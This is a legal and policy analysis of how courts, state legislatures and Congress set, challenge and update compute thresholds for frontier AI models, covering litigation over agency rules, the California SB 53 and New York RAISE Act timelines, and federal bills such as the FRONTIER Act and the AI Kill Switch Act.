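A company can challenge a rule in court before breaking it or facing a penalty. Lubbers, in *Universal Injunctions Are Severely Limited, But What About Universal Vacatur?*, dates the era of such early challenges from the Supreme Court's 1967 *Abbott Labs* decision. The challenger must show that the rule harms it, which is usually easy for a company the rule regulates. States, trade associations and people who want a stricter rule can also sue if they can show harm. Filing a suit does not suspend the rule, so a challenger who wants to stop or delay it needs one of three court orders.

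| Order | When a court can issue it | What the challenger must show | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | While the case is pending | Probable success and lasting harm without a stay; the court also weighs the public interest | Suspends the rule |
| Injunction | During the case or at the end | Much the same, but actual success if the order is permanent | Forbids officials to enforce the rule against the challenger or, if universal, against anyone |
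| Vacatur | At the end of the case | That the rule is unlawful | Cancels the rule for everyone |

Judges may refuse a stay or an injunction even when the challenger has a strong case. They have less freedom to refuse vacatur, which is the ordinary remedy for an unlawful rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). In limited circumstances, a court will send a flawed rule back to the agency but leave it in force while the agency fixes it. An agency that chose a sensible compute threshold but explained it badly could ask for this, because vacatur would free developers from the rule while the agency rewrote its explanation.

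The Clean Air Act generally gives challengers 60 days to sue over a rule, but the default limit for suits against the federal government is six years. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six years start when the rule first injures the challenger. An AI company founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a threshold an agency set in 2027.

### Two rules that companies never had to follow

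| Step | Clean Power Plan | Non-compete ban |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | June 2014 | 5 January 2023 |
| Final rule announced | 3 August 2015 | 23 April 2024 |
| First order against it | 9 February 2016, stay | 3 July 2024, injunction for the plaintiffs only |
| Ruling on the agency's authority | 30 June 2022 | 20 August 2024, with vacatur |
| Agency gave it up | 2019, by repeal | 5 September 2025, by dropping its appeal |

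The Clean Air Act let the EPA base pollution limits on the "best system of emission reduction". For the Clean Power Plan, the EPA decided that this system included generating less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar power. The D.C. Circuit refused to stay the plan in January 2016, but the Supreme Court stayed it 5–4 the next month, without giving reasons and before any court had ruled on whether the plan was lawful.

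The full D.C. Circuit heard the case that September but never decided it, because the Trump administration asked the judges to wait while it reconsidered the plan. The EPA repealed the plan in 2019, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the repeal in January 2021. More than six years after the stay, the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* that Congress had not clearly authorised the EPA to move electricity generation from one fuel to another. Justice Kagan pointed out in her dissent that power companies had by then cut their emissions beyond the plan's 2030 target without the plan in effect.

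The case over non-compete clauses was quicker. These clauses stop workers from joining their employer's rivals, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimated that they bound about 30 million people. Ryan, a Texas tax firm, sued on the day the commission voted to ban them. In July Judge Ada Brown blocked the ban, but only for Ryan and the business groups that had joined the suit. In August she ruled that Congress had not given the FTC the power to make such a rule, and she set the ban aside nationwide 15 days before it was due to take effect.

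In July, a federal judge in Pennsylvania had refused to block the same ban because she thought the FTC probably did have the power to issue it. Her decision made no practical difference once Brown vacated the ban. When several companies challenge a rule in different courts, one vacatur is enough to undo it, even if the agency wins every other case.

The FTC appealed but dropped the case after President Trump changed the agency's leadership. The agency had taken 474 days to get from the proposal to the final vote, and the litigation took another 500. The court had already vacated the rule, so the new commissioners didn't need to propose a repeal and take comments on it.

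Other agencies have used the courts in a similar way. The newsletter Executive Functions reports that Judge Reed O'Connor vacated a 2024 Justice Department rule on immigration cases after Texas and the department jointly asked him to. An agency can also postpone its own rule while a suit is pending. A rule is therefore especially vulnerable to a lawsuit filed late in a presidency, because the next administration may not defend it. Assigning the rulemaking to an independent commission offers little protection, since the Supreme Court expanded presidential control over such agencies in its latest term (The Regulatory Review, *The Supreme Court’s 2025-2026 Regulatory Term*, 2026).

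### How often opponents sue and win

Scholars and officials have often repeated that opponents challenge 80 percent of the EPA's rules in court. In *Ossification's demise*, Johnson traces the figure to remarks by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, checked it against court cases and found that opponents had challenged only 26 percent of the EPA's rules and 35 percent of its significant ones.

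Ruckelshaus was closer to the truth about the most expensive rules. Johnson found that opponents challenged 75 percent of the economically significant rules the EPA issued between 2001 and 2005. These made up less than 1 percent of the agency's rules, so they barely affect the overall challenge rate. A first federal rule on frontier models would probably be as likely to face a lawsuit as these rules were, even if it cost less than $100 million a year, because it would regulate a few very rich companies.

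Most of the studies that Johnson reviews found that courts invalidate 30 to 40 percent of the rules they decide on. Given the rates of challenge, courts would strike down 11 to 14 percent of the EPA's significant rules and 23 to 30 percent of its economically significant ones. The true shares are probably lower, since some challengers settle or withdraw before a judge rules. But the studies predate *Loper Bright*, so agencies may lose more often now.

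More recent counts mostly cover other kinds of government action. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) found 50 cases of courts issuing nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration up to June 2026. Many concerned executive orders and the withdrawal of federal funds. Of the 16 most recent, only one was plainly against an ordinary regulation, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule on personal financial data. The count therefore doesn't measure how often agencies now lose lawsuits over notice-and-comment rules.

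### Trump v. CASA and the future of vacatur

The Supreme Court restricted universal injunctions on 27 June 2025 in *Trump v. CASA*, a case about President Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship. Justice Barrett wrote for six justices that a federal court may not grant an injunction broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. The Court based this on the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gives federal courts their general power to grant injunctions. It did not decide whether courts may still stay or vacate a rule for everyone under the APA, or protect a nationwide class through a class action.

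Courts issued far fewer universal injunctions after *CASA*, 16 in a year compared with 34 in the five months before. But the Congressional Research Service notes that President Trump also issued fewer executive orders, so there was less to challenge. Of the 34 earlier injunctions, 14 were still in force a year later. Courts had cancelled five, and *CASA* was part of the reason for only one of those decisions.

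The CASA decision has changed little so far for ordinary rules. Several lower courts have refused to extend it to stays and vacatur, and *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes one such ruling. A challenger who would once have asked for a universal injunction against a rule can usually ask for a universal stay and then vacatur instead.

The Supreme Court may yet restrict vacatur too. The APA tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and judges have long taken this to mean cancelling it. The Justice Department has argued since 2018, under presidents of both parties, that a court should disregard an unlawful rule only in the case before it. At a 2022 hearing, Chief Justice Roberts called that position "fairly radical" and said judges on his old court vacated rules routinely. Justice Gorsuch was more receptive. Justice Kavanaugh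 has since argued that without vacatur, people who want a stricter rule would have no remedy, because a court can't exempt them from a rule that doesn't regulate them.

If courts could not vacate rules, a bank regulator could lose to one bank and keep enforcing its rule against thousands of others. The absence of vacatur would matter much less for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies train the largest models and each can afford to sue. Separate injunctions could soon cover nearly every company the rule was meant to bind.

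### Revising a definition of "frontier model"

Opponents of the Clean Power Plan, the non-compete ban, OSHA's vaccination standard and the FAA's registration of hobby drones all objected that Congress had not given the agency the power it used. An agency could face the same objection each time it revises a definition of "frontier model".

In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, Bullock and colleagues illustrate the risk with a dispute about electric motors. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute unclear and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the definition.

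The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024). A court would now ask whether Congress had authorised the department to define the term. If it had not, the judges would choose the better of the two definitions themselves. They could still find the department's reasoning persuasive, but would not have to accept it.

Suppose a statute covers any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, but doesn't say who determines how much compute that takes in later years. In 2028 an agency sets the threshold at 2 × 10^25. A developer whose model is just above it could argue that Congress never authorized the agency to set one. Bullock and colleagues expect such challenges to succeed more often since *Loper Bright*, and think the prospect may make agencies more cautious.

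The agency might answer that the figure is a technical finding about computers, and that courts still give agencies some latitude on such findings. Judges haven't settled the limits of that argument. In June 2026 the Supreme Court sent a case about efficiency standards for furnaces and water heaters back to the D.C. Circuit after the government changed its position. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *SCOTUS’s GVR in American Gas* (2026) says the lower court must now consider whether an agency can escape *Loper Bright* by presenting a legal interpretation as a finding of fact. The foundation, which campaigns against regulation, thinks agencies should not be able to do this.

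The major questions doctrine, which helped defeat OSHA's vaccination standard, would be very unlikely to stop an agency from raising a threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations. It would be a much greater threat to a rule that used an old consumer protection law to require licenses for all frontier training. The doctrine may also matter beyond agencies. *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (2026), a law school casebook, includes *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the 2026 decision against the President's emergency tariffs, in its major questions chapter.

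Congress can remove most of this risk with explicit wording. It could direct a named agency to define "frontier model" by regulation and revise the definition as technology changes. It could also list what the agency may consider, such as training compute, inference compute and test results, and add "any other reliable indicator" of dangerous capability. The agency could then replace compute with another measure without having to argue that Congress had implicitly authorized the change.

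A very broad delegation raises a different objection, that Congress has given away its power to make law. At present this nondelegation argument rarely succeeds, because Congress need only supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935. But Justice Gorsuch wants a stricter test, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and leave agencies to fill in details. Bullock and colleagues therefore suggest that a statute might need to include meaningful guidance on the definition. A clause stating which dangers the threshold is meant to address would provide some of that guidance.

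Even with clear authority, the agency must give good reasons for the threshold it sets. A developer could ask why the threshold is 2 × 10^25 operations instead of 3 × 10^25, and the agency would need evidence in its record to support its choice.

### Suits against state AI statutes

A legislature that writes the 10^26 figure into a statute avoids much of this. It doesn't have to answer comments or justify the number, and nobody can sue it under the APA. But a court can still block a statute that violates the Constitution, or a state statute that conflicts with federal law.

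The federal government has begun to support such suits against state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. Trump criticised only one state law by name in the order, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

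Colorado passed that law in 2024 to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about things such as jobs, housing and loans. The AI developer xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. It claimed that the law would force it to retrain its Grok model to express the state's views on fairness, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also objected that a developer anywhere could be liable if its system affected one Colorado resident.

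The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It separately argued that the law encouraged discrimination because it exempted AI systems used to increase diversity, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the intervention as the administration's first court action against a state AI law. The department did not tell Axios whether the task force was responsible for the intervention.

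No judge ruled on these arguments. Within days, all three parties asked the court to suspend the case because the legislature might change the law, and the state agreed not to enforce it against xAI for the time being. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, 35 days after xAI sued, and, as with the Clean Power Plan, no one ever had to comply with the original. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The suit may have hastened the change, but Colorado had already postponed the law and its attorney general was sceptical of it.

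Minnesota has so far kept its law banning AI tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation and took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for an emergency order on 29 July, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge refused because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. The Justice Department then filed a statement supporting xAI, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). On 4 September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, without discussing whether the law was constitutional. xAI has appealed.

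Neither law regulates frontier models specifically, so the cases are only a rough guide to how courts would treat a compute threshold. A threshold by itself doesn't restrict what a model may produce, which makes it harder to challenge on free speech grounds, but the duties attached to it could still be vulnerable. In Colorado, xAI also attacked the law's disclosure requirements as compelled speech, and a developer could make the same argument against a duty to publish safety tests. A duty to report confidentially to an agency would probably be easier to defend.

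*CASA* may protect statutes more than it protects rules. Courts can vacate a federal rule under the APA, but that remedy does not exist for a state statute, so a challenger has to ask for an injunction. If xAI won one, the state might still be able to enforce the law against every other company. But a constitutional defeat would be harder to repair, because a legislature can't re-enact a law that violates the First Amendment, while an agency that loses because it explained a threshold badly can issue the same threshold again with better reasons.

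The other main threat to state laws is federal preemption, which normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The president can order the Justice Department to sue over a state law, but can't cancel the law by executive order. On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted wherever they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such authority. By late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling on preemption.

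## Writing the threshold into statute, in the states and in Congress

California enacted its frontier AI law 265 days after a legislator introduced the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken 317 days to propose a federal reporting rule with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and it never finished the rule. New York has since rewritten its definition of a frontier model in under three months, though no state has yet changed the 10^26 threshold. Congress has been much slower than the states.

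### How long California and New York took

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A legislator introduced its successor, SB 53, the following January, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that Assembly amendments of 5 September 2025 added to the bill the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which contains the threshold. Newsom signed the bill 24 days later.

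The New York Senate passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) almost unanimously on 12 June 2025 (IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, which they did in March 2026. The table's New York dates come from a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, except the date the original bill was introduced, which comes from an online encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

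| Statute | Introduced | Signed | In effect | Introduction to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 265 days |
| RAISE Act, original | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | Due about 19 March 2026 | 289 days |
| RAISE Act, amended | 6 January 2026 | 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 80 days |

All three took less time than the 401 days that the Cato Institute found for the median major federal rule. The comparison is reasonably fair, since Cato also counted from a rule's first public listing to its final text. But both states then gave companies time to prepare, so SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act each apply to companies about a year after introduction.

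The dates also leave out earlier work in California, where legislators argued over a definition in 2024 and the state Senate passed a version of SB 1047 that May. Counting from that vote, legislators needed more than 19 months to bring any threshold into force.

Most bills never become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). That is about 12 percent, whereas the Interior Department turned nearly 88 percent of its proposed rules into final ones. A single legislator can introduce a bill with little effort, so a low success rate is normal. Still, statutes that passed quickly come from the minority of bills that passed at all, so someone who needs a threshold changed by a certain date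 can't count on a statute to do it.

Utah's HB 286 used the same 10^26 threshold and cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again in the coming session.

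### What New York changed in 80 days

Hochul objected in her memorandum that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revision copied California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions.

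Originally, a model counted as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10^26 operations and spent more than $100 million on computing, or distilled it from such a model. The new definition drops the cost test and the distillation clause. It covers any foundation model (a broadly trained, adaptable model) built with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

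Dropping the cost test means the law will still cover large training runs as computing gets cheaper, but dropping the distillation clause means it will miss small models that inherit much of a larger model's ability. Counting later training answers one of the questions Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about compute thresholds, and it matters more now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The definition still doesn't mention inference compute or the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

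So a legislature can rewrite a technical definition in less than the 120 days that an agency legally needs, at minimum, to complete a major rule. But the conditions in this case were unusually good. The governor and legislators had agreed on the outline of the changes before she signed the original act, and another state had already written the text. Most of the changes also reduced the burden on developers. Legislators dropped a required annual independent audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and they cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

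New York also did not reconsider whether 10^26 was still the right number. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed that threshold by January 2027, when the amended law first applies. The rewrite shows that legislators can act quickly on a political bargain, but it is weaker evidence that they would act quickly when researchers find a better training method.

Even this quick amendment came slightly late. The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, according to the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026). Read literally, it applied for about a week in March before Hochul signed the amendments that moved the date to 2027.

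### One number, copied from law to law

Illinois has adopted the same definition in its SB 315, as Maldonado notes, and the main federal bill uses the same number. Copying saves drafting time and spares companies from checking state by state whether a model is "frontier", but it also repeats any mistake in the original.

A shared definition may also be harder to update. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 while New York kept 10^26, a developer whose model fell between the two would still have to comply in New York, so California's change would do little to reduce its compliance work. Each state therefore has some reason to wait for the others or for Congress. SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits the law's purposes.

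The compute threshold matters less than it might because both states reserve the heaviest duties for large companies. To count as a "large frontier developer," a company must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company whose model exceeds 10^26 operations must publish only a basic report about it, according to a California State Assembly analysis, though it must also report serious safety incidents. The revenue test limits the burden on developers of harmless models as more of those models cross the threshold, but it doesn't extend the rules to dangerous models below the threshold, whoever built them.

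### Congress since June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors put most of it into 11 smaller bills, which the House Science Committee approved in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process."

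The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The House referred it the same day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a package combining the pieces.

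Instead, the sponsors began to disagree. The original bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

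Democrats won both chambers in November, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. The next Congress may be more eager to act, but some incoming committee leaders were already trying to protect their jurisdictions by lobbying against a special AI committee. At a conference on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, did not expect one either (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

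Scope partly explains the contrast with the states. New York was amending one law on one subject, while the Great American AI Act also covered research funding, teacher training and much else. Congress has acted quickly on narrow questions. For example, it restored the drone registration rule with one sentence in a defence bill. A short amendment that changed only a number could also pass quickly, but Congress would first have to pass a law that sets the number.

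### A federal power that only goes up

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, without Congress having to amend it, but could not lower it. The same limit applies to the bill's tests for a company's revenue and spending on AI.

This seems inconsistent with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold meant to capture dangerous models. If the Under Secretary concluded in 2029 that the right figure was 2 × 10^25, they could only leave 10^26 in place and ask Congress to act.

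The restriction assures small developers that an official can't suddenly bring them under the law, the kind of surprise that Arnold and Bernardo found both companies and legislators fear. However, an official could then correct a threshold that covers too many developers but not one that covers too few.

Even raising the threshold would be slow. The bill requires notice and comment for every regulation, and a new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after the final rule is published. With a 60-day comment period, the minimum would be 240 days, twice the ordinary minimum for a major rule. The wait is hard to justify as preparation time, since a higher threshold only frees companies from duties. Perhaps the sponsors wanted Congress and the public to have time to object. Congress once required the same 180-day wait for new supercomputer export levels, then cut it to 60 days.

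The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result with reasons. At the growth rate Epoch AI projects, the largest training runs would grow about 21-fold between reviews. The update clause sets no penalty for a late review, so the old thresholds would stay in force until it was done, as the EPA's air quality limits do. But companies would have a motive to press for higher thresholds, as computer makers did with export limits.

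A separate emergency power would be much quicker. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. But the power covers only frontier models as the bill defines them, so the Secretary could not use it against a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

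The argument over state laws therefore also affects the threshold. Under the original bill, if the federal threshold missed dangerous models, a state could not extend the same duties to their developers. Under Trahan's outline it apparently could, so a state might correct the threshold while Congress or the Under Secretary did nothing. Developers would then face different thresholds in different states, which the industry wants federal law to prevent.

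### Deadlines of 180 and 90 days

The FRONTIER Act would also give the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to finish three sets of regulations: minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, licensing of the independent bodies that check the largest developers, and definitions of which changes to a model or a plan trigger new duties. The office that would write these regulations doesn't exist yet, and a 60-day comment period would leave it four months for drafting, White House review and answering comments.

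A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets an even shorter deadline, giving the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write the rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and it was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

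The department's record suggests that 90 days is optimistic. In March 2022 Congress ordered it to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, allowing two years for the proposal and another 18 months for the final rule. The department published the proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The Kill Switch Act rule should be easier to write, because it would cover a handful of companies rather than many industries. But a 60-day comment period would take up 60 of the 90 days. A statutory deadline alone is not good cause for skipping comment, so Congress would do better to authorise an interim final rule explicitly.

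The Kill Switch Act bases its threshold on cost and revenue rather than compute. It covers a system that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices, if the company offering it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The cost test partly adjusts itself, because $100 million buys more computing every year. If the final text matches this description, the revenue test has a serious flaw. It would exempt the newest and least understood models, because they have no revenue from the previous year. It would also exempt models used only internally, like the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared.

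### Ways to keep a threshold current

Legislators have tried or proposed several ways to update a definition. The table compares them by who can act, when they must act, and what happens if they don't.

| Design | Who can change coverage | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in statute, yearly advice (SB 53) | The Legislature | Advice due by 1 January 2027, then yearly; none for the Legislature | 10^26 stays |
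| Number in statute, yearly advice (amended RAISE Act) | The legislature | Advice due yearly from 2028; none for the legislature | 10^26 stays |
| Agency sets the number (final SB 1047) | California's Government Operations Agency | 1 January 2027 | 10^26 stays until the agency acts |
| Agency may only raise it (FRONTIER Act) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Review at least every two years | 10^26 stays |
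| Regulator may amend the number or add single models (EU AI Act) | European Commission | None fixed | 10^25 stays |
| Cost of training (AI Kill Switch Act) | Congress | None | The compute needed for coverage rises as prices fall |
| Capability test (SB 1047 in May 2024) | Nobody needs to change it | None | Coverage widens as training improves |

Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but elected legislators make the decision. If the Legislature received the first report on 1 January 2027 and took as long to act as it did on SB 53, a new threshold would apply from about January 2028. The largest training runs would have grown 4.6-fold in the meantime on Epoch's projection.

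The statute also steers the department towards a compute threshold. The department's recommendations should help developers find out before training whether the law covers them, keep that decision simple, and let outsiders verify it. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, while a capability test fails the first because it needs a finished model. These instructions to the department suit a law meant to follow the frontier, but they leave a gap. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

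New York's act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that may adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. Cooley points out that California's law contains no similar grant. But New York's act doesn't expressly let the office change the 10^26 threshold, and Bullock and colleagues explain that a regulation generally can't override a definition in a statute. The office could therefore ask covered companies for new information fairly quickly, but would probably need legislation to cover additional models.

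SB 1047 would have gone further. Had Newsom signed it, the Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure itself from 1 January 2027, the date by which California is now due to receive a recommendation. The agency would also have set a separate figure for models that developers make by fine-tuning others. If it had missed that date, the original figures of 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 would have continued until it acted. This default would have kept models covered, but it would also have removed any penalty for being late. The agency could have changed only those figures, so if compute had stopped predicting danger, California would still have needed a new statute.

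The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed broader powers in a model bill that would have let an agency modify the definition itself. The agency could then replace compute with test results, or lower the threshold after a breakthrough. If it did nothing, the definition in the statute would remain. But a court may scrutinize a broad delegation more closely, and a new administration could use the same power to exempt nearly every AI model.

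The European Commission can amend the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, but it can also designate a single model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities or impact, without changing the threshold for other models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. None of the US statutes and bills in the table includes a power to designate individual models below the threshold, although it would address the error that the FRONTIER Act leaves open. Someone would still have to notice the model, and its developer would have no duty under the rules for larger models to report it beforehand.

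A capability test needs no scheduled update, but someone has to apply it. Under the May 2024 version of SB 1047, developers would have used common benchmarks to judge for themselves whether a new model matched one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and a regulator who disagreed would have had to argue the point in court. Because the standard stays fixed at 2024 performance, it would suit a law concerned with a fixed level of danger, but by now it would also cover a great many ordinary models.

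### The thresholds that companies set

The 10^26 figure determines only which developers must comply. SB 53 requires each large developer to choose its own thresholds for the abilities that would make a model potentially catastrophic, and to publish a framework describing how it tests for them. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

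According to the Assembly's analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. This can keep the technical detail far more current than any rulemaking could. A company that discovers a new danger in March can revise its tests in April without waiting for a proposal, comments or a vote. It can also loosen a threshold that has become inconvenient, and the law requires only that it publish a justification.

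The FRONTIER Act would add outside checks. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year, twice as often as the compute threshold. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification body to assess their safety measures. To get a licence, the body would have to explain how it will keep its tests current as the technology changes. It could lose the licence if those tests became obsolete, which gives it a stronger incentive to update them than any of these laws gives an agency to update a threshold. That incentive would still depend on the Under Secretary noticing that the tests were out of date and being willing to revoke the licence.
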